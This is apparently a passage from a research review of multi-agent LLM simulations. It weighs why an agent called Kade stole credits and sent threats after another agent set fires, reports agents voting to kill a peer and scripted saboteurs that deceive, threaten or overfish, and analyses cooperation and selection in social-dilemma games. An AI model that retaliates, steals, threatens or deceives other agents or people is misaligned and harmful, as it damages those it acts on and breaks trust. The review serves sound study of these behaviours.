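Retaliation doesn't explain everything, though. Flora's arson continued after Kade's thefts and reached 12 buildings on day 12, yet Kade did nothing further in response. An agent that always retaliated would probably have acted again, unless the later fires spared the places it cared about. The published record doesn't list which buildings burned on which day.

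Self-defence, like retaliation, responds to an attack, but it aims to prevent the next one. We would therefore expect an agent defending itself to weaken the attacker, warn it off or seek protection. Stealing Flora's credits could have served this purpose by leaving it unable to recharge, but the thefts didn't stop the fires. Kade's message also sounds more like a reproach than a warning. It would help to know whether Kade filed a complaint with the police or proposed Flora's removal at the town hall, but Akkil and colleagues don't report either.

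### Did the role or the prompt cause it?

Kade's role may have made it bolder than Lovely. Its instructions were to take the risks that other agents avoided, and included the line "If you're not risking something real, you're not doing your job". Lovely's role was to be the city's "memory and conscience", and to ask whether things should be done at all. If these roles determined the agents' behavior, Kade should have committed more offenses than Lovely in every town, whichever model it ran on.

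Kade's role can't have been enough on its own to cause violations, because Kade had the same instructions in the all-Claude town and committed none there. In the all-Grok town, its violation rate was below average. Akkil and colleagues therefore argue that violation rates follow the model and not the role. Their comparison doesn't isolate the model's effect, because Kade ran on Claude in the mixed town and on Grok in the all-Grok town, and six of its nine neighbours also ran on different models in the two towns. A role could also still matter once someone provokes the agent. We don't know whether Flora burned Lovely's home too, so we can't tell whether Lovely was less inclined to retaliate or hadn't faced the same provocation.

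Even without provocation, agents could gain influence by threatening others and credits by stealing. If these incentives drove Kade, it should have made threats when its influence was low and stolen from any neighbour within reach when it was short of credits. Its long clean record under the same prompt in the all-Claude town suggests that they weren't sufficient either. They could have shaped how Kade retaliated, because the town supplied tools for threats and theft. A record of Kade's influence and credits on day 10 would show whether it needed either.

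The deaths of other agents could also explain why Kade stopped. As agents died, the survivors had fewer neighbours to attack and fewer who might attack them, so violations should fall for everyone even if no agent's norms changed. But Flora was still setting fires on day 12, so Kade had at least two more days to act against the same target and didn't.

During those days, the two Claude agents were busy with other things. On day 12, Lovely published a statistical analysis of 2,110 of the town's logged actions, relating each agent's aggression to its scientific output. Lovely cited an earlier paper by Kade and recorded four predictions, with probabilities, to be scored later. Akkil and colleagues don't vouch for the analysis's numbers. But Lovely was documenting its neighbours' aggression two days after the thefts, so it doesn't seem to have started to accept such behaviour.

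### What the mixed town did reveal

The episode still has some value. The all-Claude town's clean record looks sound. Akkil and colleagues had a language model check the logged actions for threats as well as crimes, and it flagged only deception there, although failed requests left up to 200 actions unchecked. A developer with only that record might have concluded that Claude agents don't threaten or steal in this kind of town, but one act in the mixed town is enough to refute that.

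An agent that learned nothing from its neighbours may still retaliate. An assistant working for a customer shouldn't steal from another company's assistant, even if it believes the other one cheated first. It may be wrong about who was responsible, and the theft could start a feud.

Akkil and colleagues present their observations as illustrations, not causal claims. But elsewhere they generalise from Kade's case, writing that a model with no violations in a cooperative population "will" retaliate in one with different norms. One agent's behaviour in one run can show only that this is possible. Lovely is an exception to the rule, unless it had no cause to retaliate.

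They also argue that developers should test models in realistic mixtures before certifying them as safe. That may be good advice, but Kade's case doesn't show that such a mixture is necessary. If the trigger was arson, a developer could learn the same thing more easily by adding one scripted arsonist to a town of Claude agents.

### An experiment that could decide

Emergence AI has since run a second season, but its design doesn't distinguish between these explanations. According to JDN's *Satya Nitta (CEO d'Emergence AI)* (2026), an interview with the company's chief executive, the season began on 29 June with the same characters and roles, models from three more developers, and unannounced shocks. 杨's *AI模拟实验现失控行为* reports the company's finding that agents gave in to social pressure after the shocks. In one scenario, they accepted false information from other agents without checking it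 and voted to kill a fellow agent. This suggests that agents can influence each other, but neither account gives violation rates by model, which we would need in order to tell whether peaceful agents became coercive.

A better experiment would rotate the models through the roles, so that each model plays Kade, Lovely and Flora equally often. This would separate the effect of a model from the effect of its instructions. Half of the runs could also leave out the prompt's suggestion that intimidation restores influence.

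The next step would be to vary the number of aggressive agents, for example with none, one, three or five in a town of ten. These agents should follow a script, because an unscripted Flora might respond to Kade, making it hard to tell who had influenced whom. The script would have them burn the home of the agent under study in some runs, and only other agents' homes, while it watched, in others. If the agent is retaliating on its own behalf, it should offend only when it is a victim. If it is adopting norms, it should also offend after seeing others break the rules, and some of its victims should be agents that have done nothing wrong.

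Halfway through, the researchers would remove the aggressors. Retaliation should then end, while a learned norm should persist for at least a while. They could also copy an agent's memories into a new town of peaceful strangers. Robbing the strangers would show that the agent had learned a norm, while only complaining about Flora would show that it held a grudge.

All of this needs to be repeated over multiple runs. The sample size is the number of runs, because an agent's thousands of actions within a run are not independent. Suppose the agent committed at least one violation in five of ten runs with an arsonist and in none of ten runs without one. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time. Ten runs per condition would be enough to detect a strong effect, but not a rare one, such as a single episode in a fortnight.

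Fifteen-day runs are expensive, but much of the question could be answered with shorter ones. If the company still has the mixed town's state from before the fires that hit Kade's home, it could restart the town from that point many times and burn the home in only half of the restarts. Kade would have the same memories, neighbours and role in both cases. If Kade robbed Flora only after losing its home, the fire would explain the theft better than nine days among coercive agents. If Kade robbed Flora just as often with its home intact, the company's explanation would look much stronger, particularly if Kade also started to rob agents that had never harmed anyone.

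## Do cooperative agents stay cooperative among selfish partners?

Kade's retaliation was one episode in one run. Controlled experiments can repeatedly place cooperative agents with selfish ones, and they have found four kinds of response. The cooperative agent may keep cooperating and be exploited, withdraw its effort, retaliate, or get the others to cooperate. Exploitation and withdrawal are the best documented. No experiment has yet shown that selfish partners make a cooperative agent permanently selfish, but none has properly tested for it.

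The source of the selfishness varies across these experiments. Some researchers mix agents that run on different models, which directly tests how developers' models treat each other. Others run every agent on the same model and prompt some to be selfish, or replace the partners with a fixed script.

### A new disposition or the same rule?

An agent that plays tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. Over ten rounds, it cooperates ten times with a partner that always cooperates, but only once with a partner that always defects. Its cooperation rate drops from 100% to 10% although the agent has not changed, because it follows a conditional strategy, a fixed rule whose result depends on what others do. If its disposition had changed, the rule itself would be different, and the agent would act differently in a situation it had met before.

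*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) defines two rates that help distinguish a change in an agent's disposition from a response to its partner's moves. The reciprocation rate is how often an agent cooperates just after its partner has cooperated, and the forgiveness rate is how often it cooperates just after its partner has defected. For tit-for-tat, these are 100% and 0%, whoever the partner is. If selfish partners had changed an agent's disposition, its rates should shift and not return to their old values when its partners become more cooperative.

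Affonso had 25 models play each other and a set of fixed strategies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. In the last of the ten rounds, when a partner could no longer punish a defection, Claude Opus 4.6 agents still cooperated 57% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro agents cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds but never in the tenth. Their cooperation seems to have depended on there being a next round, so a tester who stopped the game early would have overestimated their reliability.

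Whether an agent cooperates also depends on its instructions. *CoopEval* (2026) gave agents selfish goals, and every recent model defected throughout the ordinary social dilemmas, cooperating only under added rules that made cooperation serve the agent's own interest. Any claim that a model is cooperative, or stays cooperative, therefore needs to specify the goals in its prompt.

### Paying for partners who never pay

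*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on exploitation and withdrawal. In its game, six players start with 40 units each. The game lasts ten rounds, and every round each player adds nothing, 2 units or 4 units to a common pool. The group's target is 120. If the players meet it, they keep whatever they have not paid in. If they fall short, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings with a probability that the players know. An equal split of the target is 20 units each, or 2 per round.

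In one set of games, a single agent played with five scripted partners that always paid the same amount. The agent didn't know about the scripts, but it could see every past payment. When the partners always paid 0, the agent couldn't reach the target of 120 alone, so anything it paid was wasted. An agent that paid 2 a round couldn't be sure of this at first, but it could after six rounds. The pool then held 12, and even if all six players paid the maximum in the four remaining rounds, they would add only 96, for a total of 108.

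The table shows the average total that each model's agent paid, over 50 games with each kind of partner.

| Model | Partners always pay 0 | Part of that paid after the target was out of reach | Partners always pay 2 | Partners always pay 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 0.1 | 21.1 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.9 | 0.2 | 20.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 4.5 |
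| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 12.1 | 18.1 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 11.1 | 29.9 | 32.9 |

Claude, Gemini and GPT agents contributed for a while, then stopped almost completely once the target was out of reach. Qwen and Grok agents kept contributing and let their partners exploit them. A partner that contributed nothing finished about 15 units ahead of Qwen and Grok agents in expected payoff, compared with 4 to 7 units ahead of the other three. That gap would count against Qwen and Grok wherever users choose models by results.

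Qwen and Grok agents were exploitable in different ways. Qwen agents paid far more when their partners paid nothing than when their partners paid their share, perhaps to make up the shortfall. Grok agents hardly reacted to their partners. Their opening move accounted for 74% of the variation in how much they paid, while the kind of partner they had accounted for 2%.

These agents seem to stop paying when payment no longer looks necessary or useful, which explains the withdrawals more simply than retaliation or imitation of selfish partners does. The same three models also cut back beside partners who always paid 4, because the group would then reach the target without them. GPT agents paid less beside those partners than beside partners who paid nothing, which neither retaliation nor imitation would explain.

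Huynh and colleagues tested a rule of this kind on the games that used their standard prompt. The rule is to pay 2 until the target is reached or out of reach, then pay nothing. It correctly predicts 99% of the Gemini agents' moves, 92% of the GPT agents' and 86% of the Claude agents'. That is only modestly better than always guessing 2, which gets 96%, 89% and 81%. But a rule that copies the group's average does no better than always guessing 2 for Claude or Gemini, and only slightly better for GPT. These agents were following a conditional strategy when they stopped paying. The scripted partners never became more cooperative, so the games can't show whether the agents would have started paying again.

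These agents may also have been less cooperative to begin with than they seemed. With a neutrally worded prompt, Claude agents paid 18.0 units on average even when the risk of catastrophe was zero and the pool protected nothing. When Huynh and colleagues added that only the player's own cash mattered, the average fell to 0.3. With the same instruction but some risk of catastrophe, Claude agents still paid about 20. Part of their apparent generosity was a habit of paying an equal share when the prompt gave them no goal.

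### Mixing the models themselves

Huynh and colleagues also mixed two models in the same game, running 1,500 games that covered every pair of models and every split of the six seats. Here the differences between agents come from the models. Grok agents habitually overpay, but a Grok majority made the other agents less generous, contrary to what we would expect if agents adopted the habits of those around them. A lone GPT agent paid 10.5 units beside five Grok agents, compared with 19.1 beside five agents running another model. For Gemini the payment fell from 19.8 to 14.6, and for Claude from 21.2 to 16.1. Claude and Gemini agents mostly saved money by stopping payments when the pool was full, while GPT agents also paid less before that point.

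The tables with Qwen agents are less informative about how cooperative agents respond, because Qwen agents defected too late for anyone to react. They usually paid 2 per round for nine rounds and then nothing. When every player had to pay 2 in the last round to reach the target exactly, Qwen agents skipped the payment 92% of the time. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of five Claude agents and one Qwen agent reached it every time, because Claude agents tend to pay slightly more than their share and the surplus covered the missing payment.

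Smaller models behaved similarly in a game where agents could also choose their neighbours. In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) linked eight agents in a network, two on each of four open models. In each round, an agent could either keep its money or pay 5 cents per neighbour to give each of them 10 cents. It then sometimes had the chance to drop or add a neighbour. The table shows the agents' cooperation rates, averaged over three kinds of starting network.

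| Model | Among copies of itself | In the mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 100% | 98% |
| Llama 3 | 95% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 | 47% | 59% |
| Phi-3 | 38% | 32% |

Mistral and Llama 3 agents went on cooperating in a group where Phi-3 agents mostly didn't. They may have been exploited less than the rates suggest, because they could drop a neighbour that never cooperated. Gemma 3 agents moved towards their more generous neighbours, the reverse of what GPT agents did beside Grok. But the prompt told all the agents to base later decisions on their neighbours' previous choices, so this too could be a conditional strategy. Fardnia and colleagues don't report how many runs the averages cover, so differences of a few points may be noise.

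### One saboteur among four

In the shared-pool game, an agent can hurt a selfish partner only by withholding money, which hurts everyone else too. In the network game, it can sometimes drop that neighbour instead. Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, gave agents more hostile options. They put four agents in GovSim, the shared-lake simulation, and prompted one of the four to behave badly in one of six ways:

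- *Greedy exploitation*: take far more than a fair share.
- *Strategic deception*: promise restraint while planning to overfish.
- *Threat*: demand a large catch and promise to ruin the lake if anyone objects.
- *Punishment*: harm anyone who breaks a limit, even at a cost to oneself.
- *First-mover advantage*: grab early and leave the others to adjust.
- *Panic buying*: overfish for fear that the others will do so first.

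The selfish agent's behaviour was nearly scripted. Before each run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote five month-by-month plans, discarded any that broke the rules and picked the one that scored best on criteria such as profit and persuasiveness. It then revised the plan after every round. These runs therefore test how well a group withstands a determined saboteur, but not how often a developer's model would become one.

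| Model used by the four agents | Rounds survived, all cooperative (of 12) | Rounds survived, one uncooperative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The right-hand column averages over all six behaviours. Greed and first-mover grabs ruined the lake fastest. Threats and panic buying took longer, and deception longer still. Groups with a punisher lasted longest, because the punisher did nothing until someone broke its limit. Kulshreshtha and colleagues write in their abstract that cooperative agents kept the system perfectly stable, but that holds for only two of the six models. Mistral 7B's agents emptied the lake at once even without a saboteur.

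The quick failures could have happened even if the three other agents stayed cooperative. Suppose the lake starts with 100 tons and what is left doubles each month, as in the original GovSim. One of the greedy plans took 25 tons a month. If the other three agents kept taking 10 each, the group would catch 55 tons a month and empty the lake in the fourth month. If the three cut back to 8 tons each, the total would be 49 and the lake would refill every month, so they could keep fishing alongside the greedy agent indefinitely. Kulshreshtha and colleagues report how long the lake lasted but not what the three agents did, so we can't tell whether the three kept their catch steady, cut back too little or became greedy too.

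The same arithmetic applies to coercion. In the threat condition, one agent demanded 25 tons a month and said it would take everything if anyone opposed it. Giving in would have kept the lake from collapsing. But in the GPT-4.1-mini runs, no lake with an uncooperative agent lasted the full twelve rounds, so either the other agents didn't give in enough or the threatening agent took too much.

The punisher is the clearest case of retaliation in these experiments, but it was following its prompt. In one sample plan, it takes no more than 8 tons a month as long as everyone else does the same. After a single violation, it takes 40 tons every month for the rest of the game. Even if the other three agents go back to 8 tons each, the group catches 64 tons a month, which empties a full lake by the third month. Because this conditional rule was in the prompt from the start, the switch is not evidence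 that the agent's disposition changed.

### Bringing an over-user round

Partners can also make an agent more cooperative. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated part of the original GovSim study and then mixed strong and weak models at the same lake. All agents had the same instructions, which Piatti and colleagues had worded to encourage neither greed nor cooperation, so the differences in behaviour come from the models. The table shows averages over three runs per group.

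| Agents sharing the lake | Months survived (of 12) | Catch per agent, tons |
|---|---|---|
| 5 DeepSeek-V3 | 12.0 | 119.4 |
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 | 95.9 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 6.3 | 43.1 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | 24.0 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 1.3 | 23.6 |
| 5 GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | 20.0 |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 3.7 | 32.3 |

In one run, a GPT-4o-mini agent called Luke fished with four DeepSeek agents. Luke caught 20 tons in the first month, while the others caught 10 each. In the discussion that followed, one DeepSeek agent asked Luke why it had taken so much, and another explained why catches of 10 tons each would let the lake refill. They proposed that limit, and Luke kept to it the next month, while one of the DeepSeek agents caught only 6.

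That extra restraint was useful because the lake had recovered only to 80 tons after the first month's catch of 60. If all five agents had then taken the agreed 10 tons each month, the lake would have shrunk to 60 tons the month after, then to 20, and run out in the fourth month. The GPT-4-turbo groups, which never exhaust the lake on their own, lasted 3.7 months with one GPT-4o-mini agent. Curvo and colleagues don't explain why, but sticking to a limit suited to a full lake would produce almost exactly that result. Even after the over-user starts cooperating, someone has to take less than the limit to make up for what it has already taken.

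Curvo and colleagues conclude that strong models can lead weak ones to cooperate. Luke's behaviour did change, but probably more because of new information than a new attitude. When the researchers added a sentence to the prompt giving the sustainable limit, groups made up only of GPT-4o-mini agents survived all twelve months and made the largest possible catch. Luke may have been willing to cooperate all along but not worked out how much to catch.

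The comparison is also unfair to the all-GPT-4o-mini groups, which empty the lake in the first harvest, before they can talk. Luke's four restrained neighbours left enough fish for the lake to last until a discussion. We don't know whether GPT-4o-mini agents could have persuaded each other to take less if they had had the same chance. A fairer test would let every group talk before fishing, then move Luke to a lake with new neighbours to see whether it still took 10 tons.

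### Do altruistic and selfish norms last?

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether norms spread and last. It compared altruistic, selfish and evenly mixed groups of ten agents. Each group shared a lake where fish regrew slowly in a harsh environment and three times as fast in a rich one. Agents chose how hard to fish and could give up some of their own resources to punish others. They had to eat a fixed amount each round, and a run ended when the fish stock collapsed or an agent starved.

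The study began with simple rule-based agents, which contained no language model. An altruist started with low fishing effort and a selfish agent with high effort. From time to time, an agent compared its payoff with that of a random neighbour and either kept its own strategy or copied the neighbour's, with the chance of copying given by

1/(1 + exp(−*δ*(*P*ₖ − *P*ᵢ))).

Here *P*ₖ is the neighbour's average payoff, *P*ᵢ is the agent's own, and *δ* sets how strongly the difference counts. The agent copies half the time when payoffs are equal, and nearly always when the neighbour does much better. A rule-based altruist among prosperous selfish neighbours therefore becomes selfish, and stays so until it copies someone else. This is a real change of disposition, but it follows from the copying rule that Gupta and colleagues built into the agents.

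Over 100 runs per condition, rule-based altruists lasted longest in the harsh environment. In the rich one, altruists sometimes starved because they caught too little, and groups split evenly between altruists and selfish agents did best. These results are hard to attribute to altruism alone, because the groups also differed in how readily they punished. The text describes the altruists as more willing to punish, but the published parameters give the selfish agents the higher probability of punishing.

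All ten language-model agents in a group ran on the same model. Altruistic and selfish agents differed by a sentence in the prompt, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or "Take as much as you can before others do". The agents didn't copy strategies by formula. Gupta and colleagues ran each of seven models ten times per condition, for up to 50 rounds.

In the rich environment, DeepSeek-R1 groups often came close to surviving the full 50 rounds, especially when they started selfish. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o groups lasted about 30 rounds regardless of how they started. Groups running on smaller models often survived longer with selfish prompts, because some altruistic groups underfished and starved. In the harsh environment, altruistic prompts helped groups running on the three larger models, but groups running on the smaller models collapsed early with any prompt. Groups that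 were half selfish and half altruistic showed no consistent advantage.

The choice of model mattered much more than the prompt in the rich environment, where the model explained 28% of the variation in survival and the share of altruists explained 2%. In the harsh environment, the model explained 6%, the share of altruists explained 2%, and the interaction between them explained another 11%.

The half-and-half groups could have shown whether selfish neighbours corrupt altruists, but survival times aren't enough to tell. A run might have ended because the altruists began to overfish, or because one of them stayed altruistic and starved while its neighbours ate well. Both would appear as the same early collapse, though only the first would mean that the altruists had been corrupted.

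This experiment did give its agents a way to change lastingly, because each agent rewrote its personal strategy every round and the new wording went into its next prompt. The group also voted on a shared policy in the same way. In one rich-environment example, a GPT-4o group's policy recommended full effort at first, but the recommended level fell to 0.6 or lower by round 30 and stayed there until the end. A DeepSeek-R1 group had settled on 0.6 by round 10. Both groups moved towards restraint, and the change lasted as long as the new text stayed in the prompt. But the agents were also reacting to a lake they could see shrinking, and the experiment didn't test whether their restraint would last if they were moved to a full one.

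One result hints that selfish behaviour can spread between agents. Gupta and colleagues reran three of the models with parts of the set-up removed. Groups that voted on a policy but couldn't see their neighbours' results lasted 27.1 rounds on average, and 38.2 when they had started selfish. Groups that could see their neighbours' results but had no shared policy lasted only 17.6 rounds. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents imitated whoever was earning most at the time, which on a shared lake usually means whoever was overfishing. This would resemble the normative drift that Akkil and colleagues proposed, but the drop in survival is only indirect evidence for it. The agents' written strategies would be better evidence. If altruists' strategies turned greedier in half-and-half groups than in all-altruistic ones, and stayed greedy after the lake recovered, selfish neighbours would be the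 likely cause.

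## Which dispositions spread when users copy what pays?

A population of agents can become more exploitative even if no agent in it changes. Suppose the people whose assistants share a rate-limited service compare results, and those with considerate assistants switch to assistants that take heavily. The considerate assistants have lost their users, but no assistant has adopted a new norm, which was the question in the previous section. This process, called selection, can also push a population towards cooperation if cooperative assistants get better results for their users.

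### Selection without learning

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran two markets in which agents could not learn. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered five-digit multiplication problems for 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts, had no memory, and received no information about the payment rule or their own results. Every answer earned 100 units. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for every token they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents.

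Accuracy started at 37% in both markets. Over ten runs of each, it rose to an average of 94% where errors were expensive and fell to 10% where only length was expensive. Working through a multiplication takes tokens, so in the second market the agents that did so went bankrupt and those that guessed survived. When the researchers replaced agents at random instead, accuracy drifted up to 67%, so the rewording can't explain the fall. The population became nearly useless to its customers even though no agent changed how it worked. The agents never interacted, so they weren't exploiting each other.

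### The copying rule

In most of the social-dilemma simulations, users copy each other instead of going bankrupt. Each user meets a random peer, compares payoffs, and copies the peer's choice of assistant with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*β* × payoff gap)).

Gupta and colleagues gave their rule-based agents this formula, with *β* as the weight on the peer's lead, but here it describes a person choosing an assistant.

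If three of four assistants always pay 1 unit a round into a pot that is doubled and split equally among all four, and the fourth always keeps its unit, the three get 1.5 each a round and the fourth gets 2.5. Willis and colleagues rescale payoffs so that 0 is the least an agent could earn and 1 the most, which turns these into 0.5 and 1. With *β* at 1, a user with a paying assistant who meets the fourth assistant's user switches with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.5)), or 62%. The fourth assistant's user switches with probability 38% after meeting one of the others.

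Much of this copying is noise, but if the difference between 62% and 38% stayed constant, the share of non-payers would grow from 10% to 90% in about 18 rounds of copying.

The payoff units affect copying as much as *β* does. Huynh and colleagues also set *β* to 1 but left payoffs in game units, so a peer who is 2 units ahead is copied 88% of the time. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) points out that higher stakes generally strengthen selection under this rule. In its simulation, four simple strategies coexist when the stakes are tiny, and agents that always defect take over as the stakes grow.

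### 9,216 strategies for three games

Willis and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies under either a collective or a selfish instruction. Each instruction came in four wordings, such as "benevolent" or "opportunistic". Each model first described a strategy in words and then turned it into code. They generated 512 strategies for each combination of model, instruction and game, or 9,216 in total.

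Earlier sections introduced two of the three games: the shared pot, in which contributions double, and the harvest from a stock that regrows. In the third, a collective-risk game, each player keeps 1 unit or gives it up, and everyone receives 2 units if at least half the group gives theirs up. All three games last 20 rounds.

Before simulating any copying, Willis and colleagues mixed each model's collective strategies with its own selfish ones in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256, drawing 200 random groups for every mixture. They scored each group by welfare efficiency, its total payoff on a scale from 0% (the worst possible) to 100% (the best possible).

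In the shared-pot game, welfare in Claude and GPT groups collapsed when the collective share fell to around 40%. GPT groups with a selfish majority came close to the worst possible total, and GPT's most typical selfish strategy helps explain why. It defects in the first round and stops cooperating for good after two consecutive rounds in which fewer than half of the others cooperated. A group of such agents defects in the first two rounds and therefore in all the rest. Gemini's selfish strategies were much more likely to cooperate in the first round, and Gemini groups did well even when every strategy was selfish.

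Groups in the collective-risk game did best when about half of their strategies were collective, because extra givers add nothing once the group meets the threshold. To score well, Claude groups needed about 40% collective strategies, GPT groups about 45% and Gemini groups about 50%. With a selfish majority, welfare fell faster in larger groups.

Gemini's results in the harvest game depended heavily on group size. Its groups of four did well with any mixture of strategies, but in groups of 64 even all-collective groups reached only 50% efficiency. A developer that tested Gemini only in groups of four would have missed this drop. Claude and GPT groups with only collective strategies did well at every size. The stock's two-thirds threshold for restraint doesn't explain Gemini's drop, because it is the same at every group size. Small groups more often draw an unusually high share of restrained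 strategies by chance, and the strategies may also behave differently in large groups.

### What 512 users copied

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, each with one of the three models and one of the two instructions. In every generation, the users' assistants played four games in random groups, and each user then applied the copying rule to one random peer. A user who copied took the peer's model and instruction but drew a new strategy of that type, since people seldom know exactly what strategy their assistant follows. Occasional random changes kept every combination available. Each simulation ran for 2,000 generations, and the table shows averages over the last 100 generations of 100 simulations.

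| Game | Group size | Users with collective instructions | Most common choice | Welfare efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared pot | 4 | 40% | Gemini, selfish (27%) | 65% |
| Shared pot | 64 | 11% | GPT, selfish (65%) | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | GPT, selfish (38%) | 57% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | GPT, selfish (80%) | 23% |
| Harvest | 4 | 56% | Gemini, collective (43%) | 91% |
| Harvest | 64 | 19% | Claude, selfish (38%) | 15% |

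In groups of 64, selfish instructions took over in all three games. In the shared-pot game, users mostly settled on GPT with selfish instructions, the combination that had done the most damage when it made up a majority.

The 23% in the collective-risk game is as complete a failure as the 4% in the shared-pot game, because a group of 64 in which nobody gives scores 24%. Such a group avoids the worst possible outcome, which is to fall one giver short and waste all the gifts. In the harvest game, 15% means each agent collected about 10 units over 20 rounds, compared with about 39 in groups of four.

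Selfish instructions didn't always lead to poor outcomes. When Willis and colleagues raised *β* from 1 to 4 in four-player harvest games, the share of collective strategies fell from 56% to 12%, yet efficiency rose from 91% to 94%. At *β* = 4, 87% of users had chosen Gemini with selfish instructions, and those strategies preserve the stock well enough in small groups. In the 64-player shared-pot game, the same change cut efficiency to 1%. Users copied both a model and an instruction, and the choice of model could matter more than the instruction.

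### Why small groups protected cooperation

Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection was responsible. If half of all users have collective instructions, a collective user in a group of four has only collective partners one time in eight. These all-collective groups do very well, and other users copy their members. A selfish user can never be in one. In a group of 64, the chance of having 63 collective partners is about one in nine quintillion, so collective users practically never get this advantage.

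A few lucky games can't explain this, because the results barely changed when each agent played 16 games per generation instead of four. The advantage must show up in average payoffs, and two other features of small groups also raise a cooperator's average. One is that a contributor gets more of its own money back. With four players, each unit paid into the pot returns half a unit to the payer, compared with about 0.03 with 64 players. Willis and colleagues doubled the pot at every group size, so larger groups also faced a stronger temptation to defect.

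The other explanation is that one defector has more influence on a small group. Many of the strategies cooperate only if enough others did so in the last round. In a group of four, a single defector lowers the cooperation rate that each of the others sees by a third, which may be enough to make them stop cooperating, and the defector then loses too. In a group of 64, the rate falls by less than 2%, and the defector can keep benefiting from the others' contributions. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Raising the multiplier in larger groups until each contributor again got half a unit back could do so.

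Small groups helped much less in the collective-risk game, where only 18% of users kept collective instructions. When a group has more givers than it needs, a member who stops giving earns more without causing harm. Selection therefore steadily removes the surplus that would protect the group from its next defector.

Several assumptions limit how far these results apply to real assistants. The strategies were fixed code, so they could respond to other players within a game but not rethink their approach. The players could not communicate, so they could not agree on a quota. Every strategy also came from an instruction to be collective or selfish, and many real users would give neither. The wording of the instruction was also unreliable, since in the harvest game all three models' strategies for the word "collective" resembled their selfish strategies more than their other cooperative ones.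 The simulation also left out brand loyalty and switching costs, both of which would slow the copying.

### When agents meet in pairs

Cooperation does better when agents meet two at a time, because retaliation then falls on the agent that provoked it. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), four models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In populations of 12, agents with higher payoffs were more likely to be copied, and each run continued until one of the three attitudes had taken over.

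From an even start, aggressive strategies took over in 2% to 27% of runs, depending on the model and prompt, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They did poorly because cooperative strategies retaliated. With the standard prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies earned about 1.9 a round against its cooperative ones, while two cooperative strategies earned 3.0 each against each other.

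Aggression was much harder to dislodge once it was common. When eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive and each move had a 10% chance of flipping by accident, aggressive strategies took over in 52% to 77% of runs. Such a majority would win 67% of the time by chance, and only three of the 12 combinations of model and prompt exceeded that. Aggression lasted more because selection stopped helping cooperation than because it rewarded aggression. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) also found that when agents with different personas could not communicate, which persona won depended on the starting mix.

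### Tournaments with a shortening future

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) used agents that called their model before every move. Most of its seven tournaments started with 24 agents: two copies each of ten classic strategies, such as tit-for-tat, plus two Google agents and two OpenAI agents. Every pair played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gave each agent 3 points, mutual defection gave each 1, and a lone defector got 5 while its partner got 0.

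After each round, the match ended with a probability that the agents knew. With these payoffs, defecting against a partner that never forgives benefits an agent only if it expects fewer than one more round. An agent can expect nine more rounds when the chance of ending is 10%, three at 25% and a third of a round at 75%.

After every phase, Payne and Alloui-Cros divided each strategy's score by the average score, squared the result, multiplied the strategy's number of copies by it, and rounded. The table shows the tournaments with the more capable pair of models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, both of which are now old.

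| Chance that the match ends after each round | Gemini's cooperation rate | OpenAI's cooperation rate | Gemini copies, start to end | OpenAI copies, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% | 2 to 2 | 2 to 3 |
| 25% | 77% | 87% | 2 to 2 | 2 to 2 |
| 75% | 2% | 96% | 2 to 16 | 2 to 0 |

When matches were likely to end at once, Gemini agents almost always defected, and OpenAI agents cooperated even more than before. The OpenAI agents were gone after two phases. Gemini agents spread because they scored above the average, even though the average was falling. The final population was 16 Gemini agents and eight copies of a version of tit-for-tat that opens by defecting, so nearly every match between them would have given each player the minimum of 1 point a round.

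Payne and Alloui-Cros find it intriguing that the two models' scores in this tournament were so close, with Gemini averaging 2.21 per move and OpenAI 2.17. But these averages probably cover different periods. OpenAI's agents played only in the first two phases, when there were still cooperators to earn from, while Gemini's average would also include the later phases among defectors.

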